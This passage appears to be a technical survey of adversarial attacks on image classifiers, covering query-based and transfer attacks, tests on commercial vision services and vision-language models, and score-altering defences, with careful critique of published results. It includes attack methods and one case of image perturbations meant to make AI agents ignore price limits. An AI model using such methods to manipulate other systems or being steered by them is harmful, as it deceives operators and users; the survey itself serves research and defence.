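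In a test on 100 images, step 1 took a median of 1,803 queries for one target and 5,710 for five. Weighting patterns only by the lowest target probability took 7,368 queries for five targets. Weighting them by the difference between the lowest target probability and the highest probability of any other class often failed to reach the region at all. Reza and colleagues suggest that this difference can improve just because the highest other class loses probability to other unwanted classes.

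### Results by K and number of queries

Reza and colleagues compared GSBA-K with a version of Square Attack they adapted to the top-K goals. The table gives success rates on ResNet-50 with an L2 bound of 4.

| K | Untargeted, 10,000 queries: Square | GSBA-K | Targeted, 10,000 queries: Square | GSBA-K | Targeted, 30,000 queries: Square | GSBA-K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8% | 99.6% | 35.5% | 71.6% | 70.4% | 97.3% |
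| 2 | 93.8% | 97.2% | 19.1% | 45.1% | 44.8% | 87.6% |
| 3 | 88.5% | 95.0% | 9.3% | 27.3% | 27.0% | 71.2% |
| 4 | 82.1% | 93.7% | 3.1% | 15.0% | 16.6% | 55.7% |

With 10,000 queries for each goal, GSBA-K's success rate falls by six points on the untargeted goal and 57 points on the targeted one when the attack must change four places in the ranking instead of one. With only 1,000 queries, Square Attack often did slightly better than GSBA-K on the untargeted goal. At K = 2 and a bound of 2, for example, Square Attack succeeded on 30.7% of images and GSBA-K on 25.6%.

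The targeted comparison may unfairly favour GSBA-K. For K above 1, the adapted Square Attack uses the margin between the lowest-scoring target class and the highest-scoring other class, although Andriushchenko and colleagues had rejected a targeted margin in favour of cross-entropy. This choice of objective may explain part of the widening gap.

The targets were also easier than random ones. Reza and colleagues took each target set from the network's top K labels for another photograph, and such labels tend to be related, like several breeds of dog. The ordered attacks with full access mostly used unrelated classes, so the two sets of success rates are not comparable.

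A smaller experiment varied the targets directly, using 100 images per test from PASCAL VOC, which has 20 classes and allows several correct labels per photograph. With K = 2, a bound of 6 and 40,000 queries, GSBA-K succeeded on 89% of images when the targets were the highest-scoring wrong classes, 62% when they were random and 67% when they were the lowest-scoring. Square Attack's rates were 82%, 32% and 11%. With so few images, the five-point difference between GSBA-K's results for random and lowest-scoring targets could easily be chance, but both attacks clearly succeeded more often with the highest-scoring targets.

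## Transfer attacks: searching on one model to fool another

All the black-box attacks so far use the target model's outputs to guide the search. In a transfer attack, the attacker instead runs a gradient search on a surrogate, a model they own, and sends only the finished image to the target. The surrogate provides unlimited scores and gradients, but a better score on it may not bring the image any closer to fooling the target, and the attacker can't check this during the search.

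An untargeted example transfers if the second model gives it any wrong label, but a targeted example transfers fully only if the second model gives it the target label.

### Five ImageNet networks

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared untargeted and targeted attacks on three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. The study used 100 images that all five networks classified correctly, each with a hand-picked target label far in meaning from the true one. The untargeted search lowered p_y, the probability of the true class, by raising log(1 − p_y). The targeted search lowered the cross-entropy −log p_t, where p_t is the probability of the target class.

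They made each set of images on one network and tested it on the other four. They then repeated the test with four networks as surrogates and the fifth as the unseen target. The table averages the results over all these combinations. The size of the change is the root-mean-square change per colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Surrogates | Goal | Success on the unseen network | Range | Size of change |
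|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Untargeted | 80% | 61–95% | 22.9 |
| One | Targeted | 1.6% | 0–4% | 23.2 |
| Four | Untargeted | 97% | 94–100% | 17.4 |
| Four | Targeted | 32% | 11–46% | 30.5 |

With one surrogate, the targeted search made the surrogate predict the target label every time, but the unseen network almost never predicted that label. Even when Liu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the target was among the unseen network's top five labels, the highest success rate for any pair of surrogate and unseen network was 10%.

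These are large changes. The largest change to any one value is at least the root-mean-square change, so it averaged at least 17/255, about twice the usual bound of 8/255. Liu and colleagues also made untargeted examples with a root-mean-square change below 2/255, which fooled the surrogate but transferred poorly.

### Several surrogates at once

Liu and colleagues reasoned that an image that fools several models is more likely to fool another. For k surrogates, the targeted objective to lower is

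−log( α_1·p_t(1) + α_2·p_t(2) + … + α_k·p_t(k) )

where p_t(i) is the target's probability on surrogate i and the weights α_i add up to 1. They gave all four surrogates equal weight.

The gain was large for targeted attacks, but part of it may come from changes that were about a third larger than with one surrogate. The untargeted attack improved even though its changes became smaller. Similar architecture also seems to have helped. The targeted rates were 38% to 46% when the unseen network was a ResNet and the surrogates included two other ResNets, but 24% for VGG-16 and 11% for GoogLeNet.

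The targeted images did not always fool the surrogates themselves. VGG-16 gave the target label in 97% to 99% of cases when it was a surrogate, while the other surrogates gave it in 63% to 90%. Liu and colleagues point out that the objective never requires any individual surrogate to give the target. If one of four surrogates gives the target a probability of 1 and the other three give it 0, the average is 0.25. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes two later alternatives, combining the surrogates' logits or combining their losses. Averaging the losses makes it harder to neglect a surrogate, because a surrogate's loss, −log p_t, is very large when its p_t is close to 0.

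### The test on Clarifai

Liu and colleagues also sent their images to Clarifai, a commercial service whose model, training data and labels they did not know. Most of the untargeted examples transferred. Of the targeted examples made with four surrogates, 76% received labels unrelated to the true class, but only 18% received labels close to the target. With VGG-16 as the only surrogate, the figures were 57% and 2%.

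The 18% comes from a loose and subjective test. Clarifai's labels differ from ImageNet's, so Liu and colleagues judged by eye whether the labels it returned were close enough to the target. For example, when they altered a photograph of a dogsled with "rose hip" as the target, Clarifai returned "cherry", "branch" and "fruit". An attacker who needed one exact label would have succeeded less often.

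### Why the target label gets lost

An untargeted example only has to leave the region of images that a model assigns to the true class. If the edge of that region is in roughly the same place for two models, one change can move the image across both edges. A targeted example has to land inside the region of one particular wrong class, and that region may be in a different place for each model.

Liu and colleagues took a photograph of an anemone fish and recorded the labels that five networks gave to points on a plane through it, with one axis along VGG-16's gradient and the other in a random direction. The boundary of the true class's region was similar across the five networks. Further out, the labels differed even among the ResNets. Each network gave at most 21 of the 1,000 labels anywhere in the plane, so most targets could not be reached within it. This helps explain why a single gradient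 step rarely reaches a chosen target, even on the surrogate.

A second plane ran towards a targeted example made with four surrogates, which were all the networks except ResNet-101. The regions the surrogates classified as the target overlapped closely. ResNet-101's region for the target was in nearly the same place but much smaller.

These planes are thin slices through the space around one photograph, so it is still a conjecture that the same geometry explains the gap in general. The gradients of different networks were almost at right angles, so the networks do not share a steepest direction away from the true class. A large enough step can leave the true class's region even in a direction that is not the steepest, which may be why the larger changes transferred better.

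Two other conjectures concern the target. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, suggest that targeted transfer depends on features that people also recognise, such as parts of the target object, because different models are likely to learn these. As evidence, they report that perturbations began to look like the target class when they removed the limit on perturbation size. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) proposes that attacks with more specific targets transfer less well. An attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier has ten possible labels, whereas an attack that must make a speech recogniser output a given five-word sentence has about 10^26 possible targets.

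Averages over many images also hide how unreliable transfer is for any one image. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) estimated an expected transfer rate for each image. For targeted attacks, these rates averaged 0.02, and none exceeded 0.6. An attacker who gets no feedback can't easily tell which images have the higher rates.

### Raising the target's logit for 300 steps

Zhao and colleagues found that earlier researchers had stopped targeted searches too soon. Those researchers had usually allowed 20 gradient steps or fewer for both untargeted and targeted attacks, because untargeted transfer levels off after a few steps. Targeted transfer keeps improving for much longer, provided that the gradient of the objective doesn't shrink toward zero.

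The gradient of cross-entropy shrinks in proportion to 1 − p_t as the target's probability, p_t, approaches 1, so the loss eventually stops guiding the search. This does no harm on a single model, because the attack has already succeeded by then. In a transfer attack, however, the target needs a large lead on the surrogate to have a good chance of leading on the other model too. Zhao and colleagues therefore maximize the target's logit, z_t, instead. The gradient of that objective with respect to z_t has the same size at every step.

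This explanation is incomplete, because their attack uses only the sign of the gradient for each pixel value, so a smaller gradient doesn't shorten the step. The direction of the step still differs, because cross-entropy also lowers the rival classes' scores on the surrogate, which may not help if the other model has different rivals. Rounding can also matter, because the gradient for the target's logit becomes zero once the computer stores p_t as exactly 1.

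Two other results fit parts of this account. Zhao and colleagues found that attacks transferred consistently worse with Carlini and Wagner's margin loss, which also lowers the logit of a competing class and stops once the target's logit leads by the required amount. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) found that dividing the logits by 5 made cross-entropy attacks transfer better. This division keeps p_t away from 1 for longer.

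The table shows targeted success rates with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and an L-infinity bound of 16/255. Every search used momentum, smoothed gradients, and random resizing and padding of the image at each step. Of these three, only the resizing and padding gave substantial targeted transfer on its own.

| Unseen network | Cross-entropy, 20 steps | Cross-entropy, 300 steps | Logit, 20 steps | Logit, 300 steps |
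|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 26.9% | 42.6% | 29.3% | 72.5% |
| VGG-16 | 17.3% | 30.4% | 24.0% | 62.7% |
| Inception-v3 | 2.4% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 9.4% |

After 20 steps the two objectives are only a few points apart, so most of the advantage would not have shown up in a short test. Transfer also depends on which model is the surrogate. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the logit attack made VGG-16 predict the target class on 62.7% of images, but with VGG-16 as the surrogate, it made ResNet-50 do so on only 11.2%.

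Success rates also depended heavily on the target class's rank on the original image. When the target was the runner-up, cross-entropy succeeded on 89.9% of images and the logit objective on 83.8%. When it was the lowest-ranked class, the rates were 25.1% and 52.8%. An attacker who would accept any wrong label can therefore do well with cross-entropy.

### Transfer to Google Cloud Vision

Zhao and colleagues attacked Google's service with images made on four surrogate models, without using queries to search. The service returned up to ten labels, each with a score of at least 50%. They counted a targeted attack as successful if the target appeared anywhere in this list, and an untargeted attack as successful if the true class was missing from it. They treated labels with similar meanings as the same.

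On 100 images, the logit objective reached the target class on 18% and removed the true class on 51%. Cross-entropy reached the target on 7% and also removed the true class on 51%. Both rates come from the same targeted images, so a search designed to remove the true class might have done better than 51%.

Later attacks reached the target more often with ResNet-50 as the only surrogate. *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* (2022) reports success rates of 48.6% for its own method and 19.4% for Zhao and colleagues' method. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) reports success on 342 of 500 images (68.4%), compared with 232 for its baseline, where success means the target appeared anywhere among the ten returned labels. Its method searches for images that still fool the surrogate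 after a further small change chosen to undo the attack.

### Newer networks and defences

Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, are harder to fool with examples made on a convolutional surrogate. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) made targeted examples on ResNet-50 and tested them on three transformer networks. The logit attack alone succeeded on 8.2% of images on average. Adding the paper's method, which spreads the attack over many regions of the image, raised this to 18.3%.

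Wang and colleagues compared many transfer attacks on 1,000 images, with perturbations of at most 16/255 and mostly with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. They allowed 10 steps for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones. The table shows one of the stronger untargeted attacks, GRA, and two targeted ones. L2T is an untargeted method that they also ran with targets.

| Unseen network | GRA, untargeted | Everywhere, targeted | L2T, targeted |
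|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 84.6% | 64.2% | 80.5% |
| ViT | 46.3% | 23.0% | 41.5% |
| Swin | 70.9% | 54.7% | 84.3% |
| Adversarially trained network | 49.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| DiffPure defence | 41.3% | 0.2% | 2.9% |

Wang and colleagues call Everywhere the best of these targeted attacks, but L2T has higher rates in their table. On the undefended networks, L2T's targeted rates are close to or above GRA's untargeted rates, though L2T takes 30 times as many steps. The same method can still have a much lower success rate in targeted attacks than in untargeted ones. Liu and colleagues' method with several surrogates reached 32% to 68% on four transformer-type networks in untargeted attacks, but less than 1% in targeted ones.

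The defences mostly stopped the targeted attacks. L2T reached the target on less than 3% of images against four of the five defences, but on 86.8% against HGD. An attack called OPS appears to reach the target on 36% to 49% of images against those same four, but these rates are so far from all the others that they may be an error.

The untargeted rates against defences probably overstate the threat, because the only success formula Wang and colleagues give counts every wrong label, including those that were wrong before the attack. Even a weak attack scored 39.7% on the adversarially trained network, so that network may already have mislabelled many of the images. The targeted tables must use a stricter count, because they show rates near zero for the same network.

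Results for the same attack also differ between papers. In Wang and colleagues' version of the logit attack, images made on ResNet-50 caused VGG-16 to predict the target class 22.8% of the time, compared with 62.7% in Zhao and colleagues' test. The success rate was only 57.2% even on ResNet-50, the surrogate. Wang and colleagues recommend newer ResNet weights, which are harder to attack, and by default they add momentum but not random resizing. Either the weights or the lack of resizing could explain the difference.

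### Commercial vision-language models

*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) used ALBEF, an openly available model, to make altered images, then asked other models to caption them. It reports success rates of 67.71% on Claude 3.5 and 67.46% on GPT-4o, compared with 52.71% and 58.70% for an earlier attack. Because vision-language models answer in free text, such rates depend on which answers researchers count as wrong.

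An attack there succeeds if the similarity score between image and text, computed by the model CLIP, falls below a reference value. This goal is untargeted and loose. If the caption of a cat photograph changes from "a cat on a sofa" to "an animal indoors", the score may fall even though the new caption is still true. Forcing the model to answer "dog" would be a much stricter test.

*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) attacks models including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. For CIFAR-10 images, its prompt instructs the model to act as an image classifier and reply with only the category name. This makes success easier to define, because researchers can compare the reply with the true label or a target, as they would for an ordinary classifier.

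Using several surrogates helps here too. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) tests image changes meant to make AI agents ignore price limits. The attack succeeded on GPT-4o 13% of the time with Qwen-VL as the only surrogate, 16% with only LLaVA-1.6, and 41% with both. Adding two more surrogates raised the rate only to 45%. The paper describes these figures as rounded and only descriptive. They concern how an agent handles prices, so they can't be compared with success rates for captions or labels.

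GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 both date from 2024, so the rates may not hold for current models.

### Testing a surrogate's directions by query

An attacker who can query the model can use the surrogate only for suggestions. Lord and colleagues do this in an attack called GFCS, which takes steps in the style of SimBA:

1. Find the two highest-ranked classes on the attacked model, and compute the gradient of the margin between them on a surrogate.
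2. Try that direction on the image as SimBA does, with the attacked model's margin as the objective.
3. If neither adding nor subtracting it helps, try the next surrogate.
4. If every surrogate's gradient fails, give all the surrogate's logits random weights and use the gradient of the weighted sum as the direction. Repeat with new weights until a step helps, then return to step 1.

The fallback in step 4 tries only directions that affect the surrogate's scores. For Inception-v3, this cuts the search from 268,203 dimensions to 1,000.

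Lord and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 2,000 images per network, with up to 10,000 queries each. They used ResNet-152 as the single surrogate and other convolutional networks in the set of four surrogates.

| Attacked network | Median queries, one surrogate | Success, one surrogate | Same without fallback | Success, four surrogates | Same without fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 6 | 99.90% | 58.55% | 100% | 98.65% |
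| ResNet-50 | 4 | 99.85% | 75.90% | 99.95% | 96.50% |
| Inception-v3 | 18 | 98.60% | 38.25% | 99.40% | 80.20% |

The surrogate's gradient is enough for most images on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and the fallback works on nearly all the rest. Adding more surrogates achieves much of what the fallback does. These medians are far below those of attacks that use queries alone, but the L2 bound was also large, at about 12 for a 224-by-224-pixel image. On Inception-v3, Lord and colleagues allowed a change of about 16, while Square Attack's L2 tests allowed 5.

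The surrogate helps because its gradient is specific to the current image. Lord and colleagues also tested SimBA with a fixed set of directions extracted from many earlier adversarial examples. These directions worked no better than SimBA's broad waves, and GFCS needed far fewer queries than either version of SimBA.

For targeted attacks, GFCS replaced the margin with log p_t, and the experiments used random targets. With four surrogates, GFCS still did considerably better than an attack that used only the fallback directions. The paper shows these results only as curves, so it gives no targeted medians to compare with the untargeted ones.

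Suya and colleagues describe a second family of hybrids, which use the attacked model's outputs to improve the surrogates. The attacker can retrain a surrogate on those outputs, or give more weight to the surrogates that best match the attacked model. GFCS leaves its surrogates unchanged and uses the outputs only to accept or reject a step. It requires the attacked model's scores. Lord and colleagues acknowledge that whether real attackers would have both scores and a good surrogate is controversial.

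## Defences that alter the confidence scores

SimBA, Square Attack and other score-based attacks use the scores that the service returns to evaluate each change to an image. The service can therefore try to misdirect the search by altering the scores without changing the label. This can make adversarial examples harder to find, but it does not remove any, because the classifier still gives every input the same label.

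A service can alter the scores in four ways:

- Return fewer scores, or round them.
- Add random noise.
- Multiply all the logits by a random number.
- Reshape the scores so that a step towards a wrong label looks like a step away from it.

### Fewer scores, rounded scores and noise

A service can make attacks much harder by returning fewer scores or only the label. Ilyas and colleagues needed about four times as many queries with only the top score as with all the scores, and more than 200 times as many with only the label. Later label-only attacks need fewer queries. An attacker who distrusts the scores can ignore them and use a label-only attack, so none of the four methods can force an attacker to make more queries than such an attack needs.

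Rounding the scores hides small changes. If a service rounds to two decimals, an attacker who lowers the "cat" score from 0.604 to 0.596 sees 0.60 both times. The attacker can respond by taking larger steps or by averaging the scores of several slightly different copies of the image. Rounding probably hinders targeted attacks more than untargeted ones, because with 1,000 classes a randomly chosen target often starts with a probability well below 0.005, which rounds to zero, while the true class's score usually remains visible.

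A service can add noise to the input, the signals between the network's layers, or the logits. Suppose it adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every logit. A margin is the difference between two logits. The attacker compares two margins, so the comparison contains four noise terms and has a standard deviation of √4 = 2. A change that really lowers the margin by 0.1 then looks like an improvement only 52% of the time. If the attacker averages each margin over 400 queries, the comparison's standard deviation falls to 0.1 and the comparison is right 84% of the time.

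Noise is also the only one of the four methods that can change the label. For the cat photograph, the "cat" logit is 0.88 higher than the "dog" logit, and the added noise would put "dog" ahead on about 27% of queries.

### A random multiplier and the cat photograph

Like temperature scaling, a random positive multiplier does not change any label, but can greatly change the probabilities. The table shows the probability of "cat" for the original photograph and for changes A and B.

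| Multiplier | Original | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.61 |

Both changes lower the score for "cat" within each row, but the service draws a new multiplier for every query. If it draws 0.5 for the original and 2 for change A, the score for "cat" seems to rise from 0.43 to 0.64. The attacker then rejects change A, even though it lowered the unaltered score from 0.60 to 0.45.

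The opposite error can do more lasting harm. Many searches keep the best score so far and never measure it again, so one low draw can stall the whole search. If the service draws a multiplier of 0.5 for change A, the attacker records 0.35. Change B can't beat that at any multiplier of 0.5 or more, although its true margin is much smaller.

### Adversarial Attack on Attackers

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, reshape the scores without any randomness. Their defence, AAA for short, takes the margin L between the predicted class and the runner-up and divides the possible margins into intervals of length τ, normally 6. The "linear" version then mirrors the margin within its interval:

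reported margin = 2τ · floor(L/τ) + τ − L

Within an interval, as the true margin falls from 5 to 4 to 1, the reported margin rises from 1 to 2 to 5. The attacker sees an improvement only when a step crosses into the next interval. A "sine" version reverses the trend only in the middle of each interval and avoids sudden jumps at the edges.

The service adjusts the logits until they roughly match both this false margin and a top score calibrated by temperature scaling. AAA can therefore improve calibration. When *Random Logit Scaling* tested the sine version on a CIFAR-10 network, the expected calibration error fell from 0.0268 to 0.0220.

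On CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity bound of 8/255 and 2,500 queries, a network with AAA kept 80.59% accuracy under Square Attack, compared with 67.44% for adversarial training, the best earlier defence. Adversarial training makes the network harder to fool, whereas Chen and colleagues acknowledge that AAA does not improve the network's worst-case robustness.

An attacker who knows about the linear version can reverse the rule and keep changes that raise the reported margin. The sine version takes slightly more effort, because its reported margin moves with the true margin in some ranges and against it in others. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) and *Random Logit Scaling* describe nearly the same response, which is to reverse the rule whenever the search stops making progress. In *Random Logit Scaling*'s test on CIFAR-10, this raised Square Attack's success rate against the sine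 version from 45.80% to 81.42%, but successful runs took an average of 2,946 queries instead of 115.

### Dashed Line Defense

In February 2026, Fu and colleagues proposed a defence meant to trap attackers in both directions. It also divides the margins into intervals of length τ, but gives each interval two branches. If b is the start of the interval and h a number between 0 and 1, the branches are:

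high: b + hτ + (1 − h)(L − b)

low: b + hτ − h(L − b)

On the high branch, a smaller true margin gives a smaller reported one. On the low branch it gives a larger one. The service switches between the branches in narrow stripes, so two almost identical images can land on different branches. With the paper's settings, τ = 6 and h = 0.3, each stripe is 0.12 logits wide. A few values show the effect:

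| True margin | Branch | Reported margin |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 | high | 5.23 |
| 4.7 | low | 0.39 |
| 4.6 | high | 5.02 |
| 4.5 | low | 0.45 |
| 2.9 | high | 3.83 |
| 0.5 | high | 2.15 |

A step that lowers the margin from 4.9 to 4.7 appears to be a large improvement, so the search accepts it. After that, every smaller positive margin looks worse, and the search is stuck unless a single step changes the label. A search that looks for increases gets stuck on the high branch in the same way.

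Fu and colleagues prove that an ordinary search almost never succeeds against a simplified version of the defence, which picks the branch at random for each query. If both branches are equally likely, the image starts with a margin of at least τ, and no step changes the margin by more than 0.5, the chance of success is at most 1 in 2,048, even with unlimited queries. The proof does not cover the recommended version, whose stripes are fixed, but they argue that the result roughly carries over because the two versions did about equally well in tests. Real attacks often don't meet the proof's conditions on starting margin and step size, and Square Attack still succeeded on more than a quarter of the images on one network.

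The paper advises against using the random version in practice. An attacker could repeat a query until both answers appear and keep the higher one, which always moves in the right direction. When the branches are equally likely, this takes an average of three queries (one for the first answer and an average of two more for the other), not five as the paper says. The recommended version always gives the same answer to the same image, so repeating a query reveals nothing new.

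The main tests used 1,000 correctly labelled ImageNet images, an L-infinity bound of 0.05 and 2,500 queries. The only attack was Square Attack, with four rules for accepting a change. The table shows the robust accuracy of WideResNet-50.

| Acceptance rule | No defence | Input noise | AAA, linear | AAA, sine | Dashed Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvements only | 1.6% | 53.3% | 73.4% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
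| Switch direction after 23 failures | 5.9% | 55.7% | 22.2% | 36.8% | 71.9% |
| Also accept half of the worse changes | 36.4% | 53.1% | 70.8% | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Simulated annealing | 58.1% | 56.2% | 61.9% | 55.9% | 60.9% |

Simulated annealing accepts some worse changes, but fewer as the search goes on. It was the most effective rule against Dashed Line Defense, so Fu and colleagues take the resulting accuracy of 60.9% as the worst case. On the other two networks, RegNet-Y and MaxViT-T, the worst cases were 66.3% and 81.4%. Without a defence, ordinary Square Attack reduced their accuracy to 3.1% and 15.1%.

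These worst cases are not convincing, because simulated annealing was a weak attack even against undefended models. It left WideResNet-50 with 58.1% accuracy when undefended, only 2.8 points lower than with Dashed Line Defense. With an L2 bound, it left MaxViT-T with 81.6% accuracy without the defence and 81.5% with it. The results show that Dashed Line Defense stops the direction-switching rule that defeats AAA, but not how well it would withstand a strong attack designed for it.

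Fu and colleagues also call their result a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy. This is inconsistent with their own table, where a defender facing simulated annealing would do slightly better with linear AAA.

The defence keeps every label, so ordinary accuracy doesn't change. The paper does not report calibration error, but the margin the defence returns can be wrong by up to 6 logits. For example, it returns a margin of 0.39 when the true margin is 4.7, which lowers the confidence from 99% to 60% if only two classes matter.

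### Random Logit Scaling

*Random Logit Scaling* (July 2026) proposes multiplying the logits by a random number drawn uniformly from a fixed range, either 0.5 to 10 or 0.5 to 1,000. It tests this defence on three CIFAR-10 networks and on ResNet-50 for ImageNet, allowing attacks up to 10,000 queries per image. The success rates below are for ResNet-50 with an L-infinity bound of 0.05. The SignHunter attack looks only for the sign of each gradient value.

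| Attack | No defence | Range 0.5–10 | Range 0.5–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 100% | 59.55% | 48.52% |
| SignHunter | 100% | 24.47% | 21.41% |
| Bandits | 99.6% | 54.21% | 27.54% |
| NES | 99.34% | 57.82% | 56.88% |
| ZO-signSGD | 79.18% | 51.81% | 48.47% |

Robust accuracy on these images under Square Attack rose from zero to 40% or 51%. The defence also weakened BruSLeAttack, which changes only a few pixels. When the attack could change up to 100 pixels of an ImageNet image, its success rate fell from 100% to 46.84% with the narrow range and 37.34% with the wide one.

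The next table compares two defences, random scaling and noise, on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The last column shows the results against Square Attack when the attacker sends each image 25 times and averages the scores.

| Defence | Loss of accuracy | Calibration error | Square Attack | Square Attack with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.0268 | 100% | – |
| Noise in the input | 3.44 points | 0.0454 | 79.02% | 94.94% |
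| Noise inside the network | 0.64 points | 0.0267 | 70.94% | 84.89% |
| Noise in the logits | 0.44 points | 0.0263 | 66.19% | 87.18% |
| Scaling, 0.5–10 | 0 | 0.0401 | 59.85% | 62.45% |
| Scaling, 0.5–1,000 | 0 | 0.0448 | 43.05% | 75.73% |

Differences of a few percentage points between these defences may not mean much, because results for a single defence vary by more than that within the paper. Other tables give success rates of 56.41% and 69.3% for the narrow range with the same network and attack. The 69.3% figure comes from all 10,000 test images rather than a sample of 1,000.

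The calibration error for the wide range, 0.0448, is almost equal to the network's error rate of 4.47%. When nearly every confidence score is close to 1, the gap between confidence and accuracy equals the share of errors. About 99% of the multipliers in this range are above 10, so the scores add little information to the label, for users as well as for the attacker.

Square Attack then does little more than try random squares. Against the wide range on ImageNet, it still fooled the classifier on nearly half the images, and its successes took only 14 queries on average. Changing the scores cannot protect an image whose label flips after a few random squares.

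*Random Logit Scaling* argues that the defence gives genuine robustness because extra queries hardly help. With the wide range, Square Attack succeeded on 44.5% of the CIFAR-10 images after both 1,000 and 5,000 queries. However, a search that had stalled on one lucky score would produce the same result. Averaging helps such an attacker far more than extra steps do. Averaging over 100 queries per image raised the success rates to about 74% for the narrow range and 73% for the wide one.

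An attacker may not need to average. Within one answer, the multiplier is the same for every class, so it has no effect on Croce and Hein's DLR objective, a ratio that does not depend on the scale of the logits. If the service returns probabilities, very large multipliers can cause the smaller probabilities to be rounded to zero, making the ratio impossible to compute. The paper assumes that the service returns the scaled logits instead, which would avoid this problem, but it does not test an attack with such an objective.

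### Gradient confusion

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, from October 2026, uses the model's own gradients to choose false scores. Let f be the difference between the two highest true probabilities, and g the same difference in the scores that the service reports. The defence tries to make this product as low as possible:

(gradient of f) · (gradient of g)

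A negative product means the gradients point in broadly opposite directions, so following the reported gradient would make the attack worse. The defence must also keep the label unchanged, and the sum of the absolute changes to the probabilities should not exceed 0.5.

Solving the problem exactly is circular, because the gradient of g depends on scores that the service has not yet chosen. The defence therefore assumes that the reported logits respond to changes in the image as the true ones do. To save time on ImageNet, it adjusts only 20 of the 1,000 scores before rescaling them all to sum to 1. The defence makes each prediction about 15% slower.

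The tests used 1,000 images per dataset and at most 1,000 queries per image. The table shows success rates for L-infinity attacks with a bound of 0.05, and for BruSLeAttack. Random scaling used the narrow range.

| Network and attack | No defence | AAA, sine | Random scaling | Gradient confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10), Square Attack | 99.38% | 43.41% | 47.31% | 30.71% |
| ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10), SignHunter | 98.97% | 32.09% | 21.06% | 14.53% |
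| ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10), Bandits | 98.03% | 38.08% | 25.11% | 28.12% |
| ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10), BruSLeAttack | 79.78% | 66.78% | 51.77% | 38.59% |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet), Bandits | 87.05% | 37.94% | 47.80% | 35.65% |

Gradient confusion was usually the best of the three defences, but AAA did better on the vision transformer ViT-B/16. AAA reduced Square Attack's success rate there from 97.90% to 26.74%, while gradient confusion reduced it to 33.83%.

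The measured angles between the two gradients are smaller than the defence aims for. They averaged about 25 to 28 degrees on ten CIFAR-10 images under Square Attack. The paper proves that for a very small random step, the chance of misjudging whether the step helped is the angle divided by 180 degrees, or about 15% for these CIFAR-10 images. The average angle on ten ImageNet images ranged from 24.5 to 84.4 degrees. At any angle below 90 degrees, a small step along the reported gradient still brings the attacker closer to success. If these measurements are right, the defence's main effect on a patient attacker is to slow the attack, more than to mislead it.

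A second theorem gives an upper bound on how far an attack that estimates gradients remains from finishing, and shows that the defence raises this bound. The attack may therefore be slower, but a higher upper bound doesn't prove that it is. Fu and colleagues make the same objection to the theory behind an earlier noise defence.

The paper also tried two attacks on ViT-B/16 that were designed for defended models, though not for this defence. The one that averages ten answers to the same image succeeded on 24.04% of images, and the one that switches direction succeeded on 30.12%, which the paper treats as the worst case. But plain Square Attack had already succeeded on 33.83%. Averaging could not have helped, because this defence always gives the same answer to the same image, so nine of every ten queries were wasted.

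The defence did not reduce ordinary accuracy, but it changed the scores more than any other defence in the comparison. On ImageNet, the changes to the probabilities added up to 0.58 on average, compared with 0.33 for random scaling and 0.28 for AAA. This is above the defence's limit of 0.5, probably because the service rescales the scores after choosing them. The paper does not report calibration error.

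### How a low query limit flatters a defence

A test that stops at 1,000 queries counts an attack that needs 3,000 as a failure, so the results don't show whether a defence blocks the attack or only makes it a few times slower. On CIFAR-10, the direction-switching attack on AAA took 2,946 queries on average when it succeeded. With a limit of 1,000 on ViT-B/16, the same kind of attack succeeded on only 40.53% of images, about half the CIFAR-10 rate. The networks and images also differed, so the limit may explain only part of the gap.

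Averaging the scores from repeated queries of the same image makes them more accurate, but it uses up the query limit faster. With a limit of 10,000 queries and 100 queries per image, an attacker can try only 100 changes. In the tests of input noise, the attacker had fewer steps left when averaging more queries, and the success rate fell from 94.94% with 25 queries per image to 84.92% with 100.

A low query limit is still realistic if the service can enforce it. Fu and colleagues mention defences that detect an attack from the history of a user's queries. If a service uses such a defence, slowing the attack even modestly could give it time to stop the attacker.

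### Targeted attacks and attacks that ignore the scores

The evidence on targeted attacks is limited. Chen and colleagues list "different attack targets" among the conditions they tested. Fu and colleagues cover only untargeted attacks, as do the gradient confusion experiments. *Random Logit Scaling* analyses the targeted margin but labels none of its experiments as targeted.

Useless scores should hinder targeted attacks more than untargeted ones, because random changes rarely produce one particular label out of 1,000. Testing this would require a high query limit, since even on an undefended Inception-v3, more than half of Square Attack's targeted runs took over 2,800 queries.

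The scores may still help a targeted attack. Dashed Line Defense changes only the highest score, so the differences between the other classes' scores remain correct. An attacker could see whether a change moved the target ahead of other wrong classes, though not how close the target came to the true class. Nobody has tested how useful this would be to an attacker.

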